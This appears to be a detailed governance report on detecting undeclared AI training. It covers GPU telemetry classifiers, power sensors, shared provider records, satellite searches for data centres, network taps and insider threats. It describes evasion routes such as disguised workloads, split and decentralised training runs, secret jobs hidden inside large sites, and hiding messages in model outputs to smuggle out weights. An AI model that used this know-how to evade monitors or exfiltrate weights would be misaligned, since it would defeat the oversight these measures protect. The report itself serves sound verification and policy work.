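Rahman and Tajdari ran the kind of systematic test against disguised workloads that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had found missing. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips report: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out over the chip's link to the rest of the computer. Taking these readings doesn't noticeably slow the chip or reveal the customer's data.

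The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, including 421 disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle machines. The researchers reduced each 30-second stretch of readings to 166 numbers, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A classifier that takes a vote among 400 decision trees then judged whether each stretch was training, and it was right 98.2% of the time.

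The patterns over time were essential for distinguishing training from other workloads. In a separate check that used only the ratio of calculation to memory traffic, 101 of 286 set-ups that weren't training fell within the range typical of training.

The classifier also worked on GPU models that were missing from its training examples. The researchers left out each of nine models in turn, and accuracy on the missing model was always above 99%. But when all the examples came from a single consumer chip, accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%. A provider would therefore need examples from a good range of machines.

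Disguising training usually slows it down, by between 28% and 69% for the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. Once it had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. To see how it would handle an unfamiliar one, they left each family out of the examples in turn:

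| Unfamiliar disguises | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Average, when the evader had not studied the classifier | 95.2% |
| Average, including evaders who had studied it | 92.2% |
| Jobs that used several chips | At least 99.6% |
| Worst family | 43% |

In the worst family of evasions, the evader knew the classifier's inner workings. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer stealing the classifier from a regulator. They have released their classifier publicly so that others can look for weaknesses, which helps both researchers and evaders. A provider would probably do better to retrain the classifier on its own machines and keep that version private.

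The 99.6% figure may not apply to a cluster of thousands of servers, because the largest test used only eight chips in one server. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on at least 100,000 chips. Rahman and Tajdari expect large training jobs to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much, and the regular traffic that Jiang and colleagues found on 1,024 chips supports this. It is also encouraging that jobs on several chips were easier to detect than jobs on one.

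The test covered only Nvidia chips, so it provides no direct evidence about Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. It also left out inference services with many simultaneous users, which are common in AI clouds and could cause false alarms.

### Whether the provider can trust the measurements

These results assume that the readings are genuine, but a customer with a bare-metal server could send the provider false readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that reliable monitoring requires the chip to supply readings that nobody can alter, sign them so that nobody can substitute others on the way to the monitor, and verify that the monitoring software is the approved version. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) found that even an H100 has no built-in sealed log of its own use. Confidential mode disables an H100's performance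 counters, and it is unclear how many of the nine measurements would remain available.

The provider could measure from outside the chip instead of relying on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not among its examples. The method requires physical access to the machines, probably all the time, which is a drawback for an outside auditor. A cloud provider already has that access, so the method suits a provider watching its customers better than a regulator watching the provider. Fitting sensors to 100,000 chips would still be a big job.

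Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor to record the current that a chip drew during its declared work, which was inference and idling. The software then flagged any current that looked different, without having been taught to recognise training. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

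The provider doesn't have to anticipate every disguise to use this method, but it does need good recordings of the declared work. If the recordings are faulty, the monitor can miss training without any sign of a problem. The provider can test the alarm by running a known training job, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every fault. The method also suits a customer who runs one inference service for months better than a cloud whose customers start new kinds of work every day. Kimpson tested it on a single chip with a very small model.

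Monfared and colleagues consider the hardest case, in which neither the computer nor the chip is trustworthy. Their system sends the chip a computing puzzle at intervals and times the answer. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer comes late.

A related test checks the chip's memory. The system fills a large part of it with random data that the chip must use to solve later puzzles. If somebody moves the data out to make room for a large model, the chip has to fetch it from elsewhere, which delays its answer. In one experiment on an H100, the data took up 60 gigabytes, and fetching it from elsewhere added more than 350 milliseconds.

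These tests could reveal that a supposedly idle chip was in use, but not what it was doing. The researchers ran them alongside inference, not training, and did not measure how often the tests gave wrong answers. Running the puzzles continuously also slowed the customer's legitimate work. The memory test barely slowed it, but took up memory that the customer was presumably paying for.

### Ten hidden jobs among ten thousand

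A classifier that is right 98% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms if hidden training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a recall of 98.9%, which means that it flagged 98.9% of the training. Its false-alarm rate was 3.06%, which means that it also flagged 3.06% of everything else. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs in a month, of which 10 are undeclared training and the others are not training at all:

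| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Other work | 306 | 9,684 | 9,990 |

The provider gets 316 alerts, and only about 3% of them are real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

This example treats each job as a single test, but the 3.06% seems to apply to each 30-second stretch of readings. A day-long job has 2,880 such stretches. If the errors were random, a harmless job would cause about 88 false alarms a day, and the provider could eliminate nearly all of them by acting only when most of an hour's readings looked like training. But the errors are probably not random, because an unusual inference service that looks like training for half a minute may well look like it all day. The false-alarm rate for whole jobs could be higher or lower than 3.06%, depending on the mix of customers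 and how the provider combines the readings.

Even a low false-alarm rate per chip adds up on a large cluster. If each of 100,000 chips had Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, the provider would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour unless it combined the signals from chips in the same job.

A large company could still handle 316 alerts a month. If each took half an hour to check, the work would occupy about one full-time employee. The provider could also use its billing records to screen out small jobs first. If 200 of the 10,000 jobs remained, including all 10 hidden training jobs, the classifier would produce about 10 true alerts and 6 false ones. However, nobody would check the smaller jobs, and a specialised biological model could be dangerous at a fraction of the size of a leading language model.

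The provider can also demand stronger evidence before the classifier raises an alert. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to accept more false alarms to miss less hidden training, while providers will want to avoid bothering legitimate customers. If providers set the threshold themselves, they will probably miss more of it than a regulator would like.

### Training is not the same as danger

The example made the classifier look better than it would in practice, because it assumed that no honest customers were training models. In a real AI cloud, many honest customers would be training models legally, and the classifier would correctly flag them all. The alerts are useful only if the provider knows which customers have disclosed that they are training models, or which are required to disclose it.

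Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development computing at three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A cloud provider that hosted one of them would have to pick out the run a regulator was looking for from a large amount of other research.

The classifier also can't distinguish a harmful model from a useful one. It would have a good chance of detecting that the biotechnology company with 512 H100s was training a model, not simulating molecules as it claimed. But if the company had admitted to training a model and lied only about the purpose, its workload would have matched its claim. Even a perfect training detector would miss a criminal who runs an existing open-weight model to write attack code, because he isn't training anything.

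Workload classification is therefore most useful for enforcing a duty to declare large training runs. Someone still has to examine the declared runs, and to do that they need to know about the data, the model's abilities and the customer's intentions, which telemetry does not show.

### When a customer splits a job between providers

All these methods assume that one provider hosts the whole job. If a customer needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and splits them equally among three clouds, each provider hosts 4 × 10²⁵, well below California's threshold, although the whole run is above it. If a single company owned all the machines, its billing system would contain the total.

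Market structure matters more when a customer spreads training across several clusters than when it uses only one, because breaking up a cloud company can leave nobody able to see all of the customer's machines.

Splitting a training run used to be impractical for large models because the parts had to exchange so much data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer training methods often need up to 500 times less communication, which makes it possible to use ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes an openly organised project that trained a model with 72 billion weights over such connections, with participants free to join and leave. The model performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar size.

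This is still far from the most advanced training. According to Epoch AI, the largest models trained over the internet before Covenant used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models such as Grok 4. Rahman's simulations suggest that much larger split runs are feasible but waste more of their computing as they grow. A customer using a few big clouds with fast connections would face fewer difficulties than thousands of volunteers on home internet.

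Customers can have ordinary reasons to split a training job. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Anthropic also moves its work among several suppliers. A provider that sees part of a larger job may therefore be looking at normal business, and it usually can't tell how large the rest is.

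### What shared records could reveal

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could reassemble a split job by sharing records they mostly have already. Their proposal works roughly as follows:

1. Each provider measures a job's total computation, its speed and the traffic between its servers.
2. It labels the job "training" if all three exceed set limits, or if the customer says it is training. If only one or two do, the label is "potentially training".
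3. Providers send the records of large jobs to one another or to a central body, using a code for each customer in place of a name.
4. Software adds up the jobs that a customer ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data.
5. If a total exceeds the legal threshold, somebody inspects the jobs.

The limit in the second step has to be much lower than the legal threshold, because parts that are each below the threshold can add up to a run above it. For a threshold of 10²⁶, Seferis and Fist suggest recording jobs from 10²⁴ upwards. All three parts of the 1.2 × 10²⁶ run would then be recorded. If the records showed that the parts belonged to one customer and exchanged enough data, the software would add them up.

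They argue that a customer can disguise a job by adding misleading activity but can't remove the computation that training requires. They accept that such crude limits will flag a lot of harmless work, and consider this better than missing a dangerous run. With a high threshold and few customers large enough to reach it, the number of inspections might be manageable.

Seferis and Fist present an argument with algorithms but have not tested it on real cloud records. They concede that it fails if the parts of a training run can train almost independently, because there would then be too little traffic to connect them. They thought such training was unlikely to work for the largest models, partly because the experiments they knew of involved models with at most a billion weights. Covenant's model has 72 billion. This doesn't refute them, since its participants still exchanged updates over the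 internet, but it weakens their reassurance about scale. Kryś and colleagues are more cautious about detection, though they agree that it will be difficult unless providers share information.

Sharing records is easier when there are few providers. Five companies would need 10 agreements for each to share with every other, while 50 would need 1,225. A central body would reduce the number of agreements, but every provider would still need to take part. If each provider had a 90% chance of contributing complete records, there would be a 73% chance of having complete records for a job split among three providers and a 35% chance for a job split among ten.

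Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host the most advanced training. This is reasonable for a whole run, but a customer who splits a run only needs providers that can each host part of it, and there are many more of those. Even if the five hyperscalers shared everything they know, they would still miss any parts that ran on smaller clouds. A concentrated market therefore helps detect split runs only if the small providers also share information, or if they have too few chips between them to matter.

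Cloud companies would also be giving competitors information about their best customers, and could run into the antitrust limits that Egan and Heim warned about. Reporting to a public body could ease both problems. The customer codes would have to match across companies, which depends on identity checks that can link a developer to its front companies. Without those checks, a training run split into three parts would look like separate jobs from three unrelated customers.

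## Detecting hidden training by the owner of the data centre

When Google trains a model in its own data centres, no outside company has a bill or a power reading that a regulator could compare with what Google reports. The same is true of Meta, SpaceXAI and any government that runs its own machines.

An owner can hide training by using a data centre that nobody outside knows about, or by running an undeclared job inside a well-known one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists these as separate problems. They require different evidence, because a satellite can photograph a building but not a training run inside it.

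### How outsiders find a data centre

Epoch AI's directory is probably the most thorough public attempt to find large AI data centres. Its researchers usually begin with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news article or a post on social media. For example, they learned from *The New York Times* about Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

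Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Permits add details that images can't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, which states the number and power of the generators. Suppliers and grid operators sometimes reveal more. Researchers can check whether a site is running by using thermal images from drones or looking for moving fans. In an image from August 2026, coloured streaks on the cooling-tower fans of a Huawei building in Inner Mongolia helped Epoch AI conclude that the building was operating.

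Epoch AI then estimates a site's computing power from its cooling. It uses the cooling capacity to work out how much electricity the computers can use, and from that the likely number of chips. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model put the towers' capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and a permit that listed the water flow implied almost exactly the same figure.

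These estimates are good enough to tell a giant site from a medium one. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of it, and they expect a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Mistakes about the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

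### What they miss

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its data centre directory covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave the coverage a year earlier as about 15%, all at 13 sites in the United States.

Much of the missing capacity is probably not secret. The researchers concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and they miss many data centres below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Coverage of China is especially thin. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of the directory were Chinese, because less can be verified from open sources there.

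The 46% also can't be taken as the chance of discovering a secret site, because most owners in the directory announced their sites or applied for permits, and an owner with something to hide would avoid publicity where it could.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how the evidence weakens as a site gets smaller:

| Size in H100 equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider could see |
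|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer reportedly recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. This is one small study, and an intelligence agency might do better. But a 10-megawatt data centre can already do a lot of computing. If 10,000 H100s ran at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

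Electricity records have a similar limit. The world had somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, few enough that an investigator could plausibly check each one. But the records of a site drawing 0.1 megawatts look like those of millions of mid-sized businesses. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government could forbid, whereas satellites can observe a site without local consent.

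Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's chip sales figures to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

That limit applies to an unknown owner, though. If Google moved 20,000 of its millions of chips to an undeclared building, the sales records would still add up, because they show who bought the chips, not where they are. Detecting hidden training by a large company therefore depends more on finding the building than on identifying the buyer.

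Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers sites under water or in old mines, and finds that satellites are more likely to spot an underwater site during construction than afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

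### A secret job using 2% of a large site

Colossus 2 in Memphis, which SpaceXAI owns, is the largest AI data centre by computing power. Epoch AI puts it at 1.11 million H100 equivalents and 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Suppose the owner of a site this size secretly uses 2% of its chips for a training run it is required to declare.

1. The job has about 22,000 H100 equivalents and draws about 19 megawatts.
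2. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they do about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. This is almost seven times the EU's threshold and nearly twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.
3. After about 130 days, the job passes California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The owner needs no new land, permits or chips, so nothing changes outside the building. Large AI data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity, which at this site would be about 570 to 760 megawatts. The secret job uses only a tenth of the difference between those figures, so even an outsider with the site's electricity bill couldn't pick it out.

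A separate building with the same 22,000 H100 equivalents would draw about twice the power at which Clymer's classifier began to recognise data centres. The owner could hide the job much better at the large site, even though the site itself is much easier to find.

The owner's advantage is growing. A 10²⁶-operation run that lasts 90 days needs about 32,000 H100 equivalents running at 40% of top speed, or 2.9% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months. If that continues, a year from now the same run will take up less than 1% of the largest site.

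A large site helps an inspector who can get inside. If 2% of the servers are running the secret job and the inspector examines 100 servers at random, the chance of finding at least one that is running it is 87%. Examining 150 raises the chance to 95%. These chances are almost the same whether the site has 10,000 servers or 100,000, so one visit to a giant site can cover as much computing as visits to dozens of smaller ones.

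An inspection can reveal a secret training job only if the inspector can recognise it and the owner cannot pause it before the visit. Telemetry classifiers would be little help, because most of the declared work may also be training.

### Checks that don't rely on the owner's word

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself. They considered rules on uses of thousands of chips over several months, and focused on governments determined to cheat. A national regulator could use many of the same methods on a company.

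The layers differ in whom the inspector has to trust. Security features inside a chip are only as trustworthy as the chip's designer, and Google and Huawei both design their own chips. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on what the owner's staff are willing to say. Intelligence agencies don't need the owner's permission, but other countries may be unable to check their claims.

The remaining two layers use equipment outside the chips, which the owner and the inspector would both examine before anyone installed it:

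- **Network taps** copy the data that chips send one another. The inspector's software then checks whether this traffic fits the work that the owner declared.
- **Analogue sensors**, such as power meters, measure how hard the chips are working. A separate, secure cluster repeats samples of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results. If it does, and the declared work accounts for all the computing that the sensors measured, there is no room for a secret job.

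Neither layer relies on the owner's software or honesty. The owner still has to allow the equipment into the data centre, and has good reason to be careful, since someone could use a badly designed tap to steal its models.

Finding a 2% job by adding up the declared work would require very accurate measurements. Suppose the chips run at 40% of their top speed. If the owner claims that the declared work used every chip but achieved only 39.2%, that work will appear to account for all the chips' use, hiding the secret job. To detect this, an inspector would have to know the declared work's expected speed to within less than a percentage point. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They expect that owners could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress on such problems.

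### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) describes a more detailed design for a network tap. It proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that crosses the boundary of a cluster. The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that anyone can calculate from the data but that nobody can feasibly turn back into the data. If even one character changes, the hash is completely different.

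The system would work as follows:

1. A device sits on every cable between the cluster and the outside world.
2. The device removes places where the owner could hide a message. It overwrites unused or arbitrary parts of each data packet's label, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no code.
3. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only these to the auditor. The owner keeps the originals.
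4. Months later, the auditor picks some of the hashes and demands the originals. The owner sends them to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the result has the same hash. The auditor never sees the text.

The owner can't invent an innocent record afterwards, because it wouldn't match the hash. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls, because simple optical splitters divide the light in the fibre and give each side its own copy of what the device sends, which it can check.

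Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the owner of a 100,000-GPU cluster would have to keep at most about 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The largest known channel for secretly sending out data is the model's own answers. AI models don't always produce exactly the same output when they repeat a computation, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and the owner could hide a message in them. These differences could carry an estimated 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the owner controls every answer. Making the computation exactly repeatable would remove most of this hidden capacity, and some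 developers can already do this under fixed conditions.

A more basic limit is that the device monitors the data centre's boundary rather than its chips. It is meant to stop an owner from sending the results of secret work out of the building. A company could train a secret model and then use it in the same building to design better models, sending out only a few short conclusions. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that catching this would take further checks on how the chips are used. They also assume that guards or cameras would stop anyone from walking out with a hard drive.

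### What exists and what is only designed

The methods that outsiders can use today mostly find sites. Those that could reveal a secret job inside a known site are much less advanced:

| Method | What it could find | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, permits and press reports | Undeclared sites | In regular public use |
| Chip sales records | Owners of chips | In regular public use |
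| Visits to count chips and install cameras | Chips that have been moved | Possible now, with access |
| Power sensors on chips | Undeclared workloads | Tested on single chips |
| Taps between chips | Undeclared workloads | Designed, with the analysis unsolved |
| Fingerprints of outside traffic | Results leaving the site | Designed, with parts on sale |
| Repeating samples of declared work | False declarations | Designed, but needs a cluster both sides trust |

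Cankaya and colleagues call their proposal "conceptual for now". Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built traffic-cleaning devices that work at that higher speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately. Whether they have a right to enter is a legal question, and cameras can confirm that the chips are still there but not what they are computing.

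Public observation also depends on very few organisations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions that SemiAnalysis has a model of the world's data centres similar to Epoch AI's, but sells it to companies instead of publishing it. If Epoch AI lost its funding, the public would lose much of what it knows about where the chips are.

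### Training across many sites

Having providers share records doesn't help when an owner trains across several of its own sites, because the owner needs no cooperation from other companies. The owner could give the secret job a fraction of a percent of the capacity at each of its known data centres. Rahman cites a 2025 study which concluded that a single training run could span 23 large data centres, linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Google researchers have since published Decoupled DiLoCo, a method that keeps a run going when some hardware fails and lets different kinds of chip work together.

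The more worrying possibility is training on many small, undeclared sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes barring owners from keeping more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside a monitored facility. A site at that limit is far too small for satellites to detect. Rahman simulated an owner that kept every site under the limit and connected them over ordinary internet lines. The owner needed about $31 million of hardware to pass the EU's threshold and $3.8 billion to pass California's.

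So a medium-sized company could, in theory, afford to evade the European threshold. Evading California's would be far more expensive, and Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only about as good as one from an efficient, centralised run with a fifth of the computing.

These results are extrapolations. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this type, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 5% of the EU's threshold and 0.5% of California's. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but the largest simulated runs used thousands of small sites. Rahman is confident that such training can cross the legal thresholds, but much less sure of the exact cost above 10²⁶ operations.

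Covenant also weakens one of the more promising checks on known sites. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart suggested dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips and severely limiting the connections between groups. Each group could still answer users' requests, but the groups couldn't exchange enough data to train a large model together. The participants in Covenant compressed their updates by a factor of about 146 with little loss of quality, so an effective limit would now have to be much tighter. Kryś and colleagues warn that spreading out a training run makes it harder to shut down as well as to detect.

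Some important work needs so little hardware that no outside method is likely to find it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 equivalents for about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Testing such techniques at full scale still takes a large cluster, which gives outsiders another chance to notice the work.

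Rahman thinks internet monitoring would do little to detect scattered training, because the traffic is encrypted and small enough to pass for household use. Chip tracking looks more promising because scattered training wastes computing power, so the owner needs more chips than it would in one building. At the EU's threshold, the hardware costs about three times as much.

The chip industry is even more concentrated than the cloud industry. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. A government with access to these few factories could track each new chip to a registered building. It would still have to find the roughly 20 million chips already sold, and it would need the cooperation of any country that makes its own chips.

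## Insiders as a threat and as witnesses

An engineer who works on a cluster in a known data centre might notice a secret training job in the list of running jobs, even though satellite images and sales records can't reveal it. She could also use her access to steal a model's weights, sabotage a training run or start an unapproved job of her own. If the company restricts her access to prevent this, it also makes her less able to notice and report a secret job.

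### The cost of restricting access

Security advice mostly favours giving fewer people access. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list 44 ways an AI developer's research methods could leak. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know all of it. At the two highest of their five security levels, a developer might need isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication. An insider at such a company could steal less, but a researcher who prepared one data set for a secret model might never learn what the model was for.

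Suppose everyone with access to a project has a 0.1% chance of abusing it in a given year. Each of the others has a 0.5% chance of noticing and reporting the abuse, as in the earlier arithmetic of observers. The same people might also be working on a dangerous project that management ordered:

| People with access | Unreported abuses by staff, per 100 years | Chance that nobody reports management's project within a year |
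|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| 200 | 7.4 | 37% |
| 100 | 6.1 | 61% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 95% |

In a calculation with invented numbers, cutting access from 1,000 people to 200 makes unreported abuse by staff about eleven times as common, because the loss of witnesses outweighs the loss of potential culprits. Only a cut to about ten people brings the rate nearly back to its original level. The calculation also assumes that colleagues act independently, which is never fully true of 1,000 people, so the real effect is probably weaker.

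Reporting also can't undo a theft. If 1,000 people had access, the company would suffer about 100 abuses in 100 years and learn of nearly all of them, whereas with ten people it would suffer one. A developer that mainly fears theft of its model weights is right to keep access narrow. But if the danger comes from management, each reduction in the number of people with access makes it less likely that anyone will discover what management is doing.

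A company can avoid part of this trade-off by letting many employees, perhaps several hundred, see which jobs are running, who started them and how many chips they use, while allowing only a few to copy the model's weights. Some secrets would still leak, since a list of jobs can reveal a company's plans, but a thief would gain much less from the list than from the model.

### Who would see the traces

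A junior engineer at the developer would have trouble hiding an unapproved job from colleagues, who share the cluster, review one another's code and want to know why their own jobs are waiting. The security team can search the records of files opened and copied, and has good reason to. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud provider is less likely to notice the job, because it looks like any other work from the same customer.

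An employee of the cloud provider who abuses administrative access leaves traces mainly in the provider's own logs. The customer may notice an unexplained restart but usually can't read those logs. Guards and cameras matter more if the culprit is a technician who attaches a device to a server. That technician may work for a contractor, whose managers know little about the machines or the customer.

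An executive who controls the monitoring can switch off an alert, choose who receives it, or tell staff that a job is confidential. The engineers who prepare the data and run the job would still see traces, at least until AI systems can do that work. So would the finance staff who pay for the computing. All of them depend on the executive for their jobs. A cloud provider's staff don't, but they would normally treat an instruction from the customer's management as proof that the customer had authorised the work.

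### How known cases came to light

None of the best-known insider cases involves secret training of a dangerous model, but they include theft, sabotage and unauthorised computing.

Paige Thompson broke into Capital One's data on Amazon's cloud in March 2019, about three years after leaving her job as a software engineer at Amazon. She still had an insider's knowledge, though no longer the access. She scanned for customers with a badly configured firewall, copied the bank's data on about 106 million people, and used some victims' cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. Neither company raised the alarm for almost four months. Then, according to the FBI's complaint, a stranger emailed the bank saying its data seemed to be on the code-sharing site GitHub. A jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and computer crimes in 2022. The judge sentenced her to time served and probation, but in 2025 an appeals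 court overturned the sentence as too lenient and ordered resentencing.

Public records contain fewer cases of employees running unapproved jobs on their employer's own machines. In 2018 Russian authorities detained engineers at a nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov for using its supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency. News reports at the time said the engineers had connected the machine to the internet, which alerted the security department. Courts later convicted the engineers.

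ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. Anonymous posts, apparently from colleagues, alleged that the intern had planted code that disrupted their experiments and had attended the meetings where they tried to find the fault. If this is true, the intern's access allowed them both to sabotage the work and to see how close the team was to discovering it. ByteDance said reports that it had lost tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated, and sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The outcome of the case doesn't seem to be widely known.

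The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who worked on software for the company's AI data centres, shows how long evidence can go unread. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google logged employees' file transfers and used software and human analysts to look for suspicious activity. Ding copied text from confidential files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 500 of them to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023.

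Google detected new uploads in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the chief executive of a start-up. Its staff searched his older activity only after that, and found the first uploads, which were 19 months old. Google had access to the evidence all along but hadn't recognised it, and its investigator had accepted a plausible story.

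Security footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* alleges that Ding allowed this so that he would appear to be at work. A colleague who sees something odd can therefore help hide it, knowingly or not.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that the judge later overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stand, and in September Ding received a sentence of 12 months less a day, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing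 secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

OpenAI discovered its suspected insider much faster. On 30 September 2026, the company found a recording device behind a television in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed an engineer checking behind the television. Older footage had shown him near the room about six times, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI said it had used its own models to help trace the device and had no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data.

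The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting conversations. A judge released him on a $1 million bond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). In a motion for his release, his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for treating the investigation as finished. The trial is due to start in January 2027, according to Ifeng's *Suspect in OpenAI bugging case granted $1 million bail* (2026).

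Logs and cameras helped investigators establish what happened at Google and OpenAI. They were less reliable for raising the first alarm, which at Capital One came from an outsider. In all of these cases the organisation was a victim and wanted to find the culprit, whereas an executive running a secret project would not.

### What studies of whistleblowers can show

The tools companies use to catch spies can also identify whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, describes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have known the contents of news stories based on leaks.

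The most systematic evidence on what happens to people who speak up comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker used news reports, interviews and academic work to record 58 details about each case, and gave ranges where the record was incomplete.

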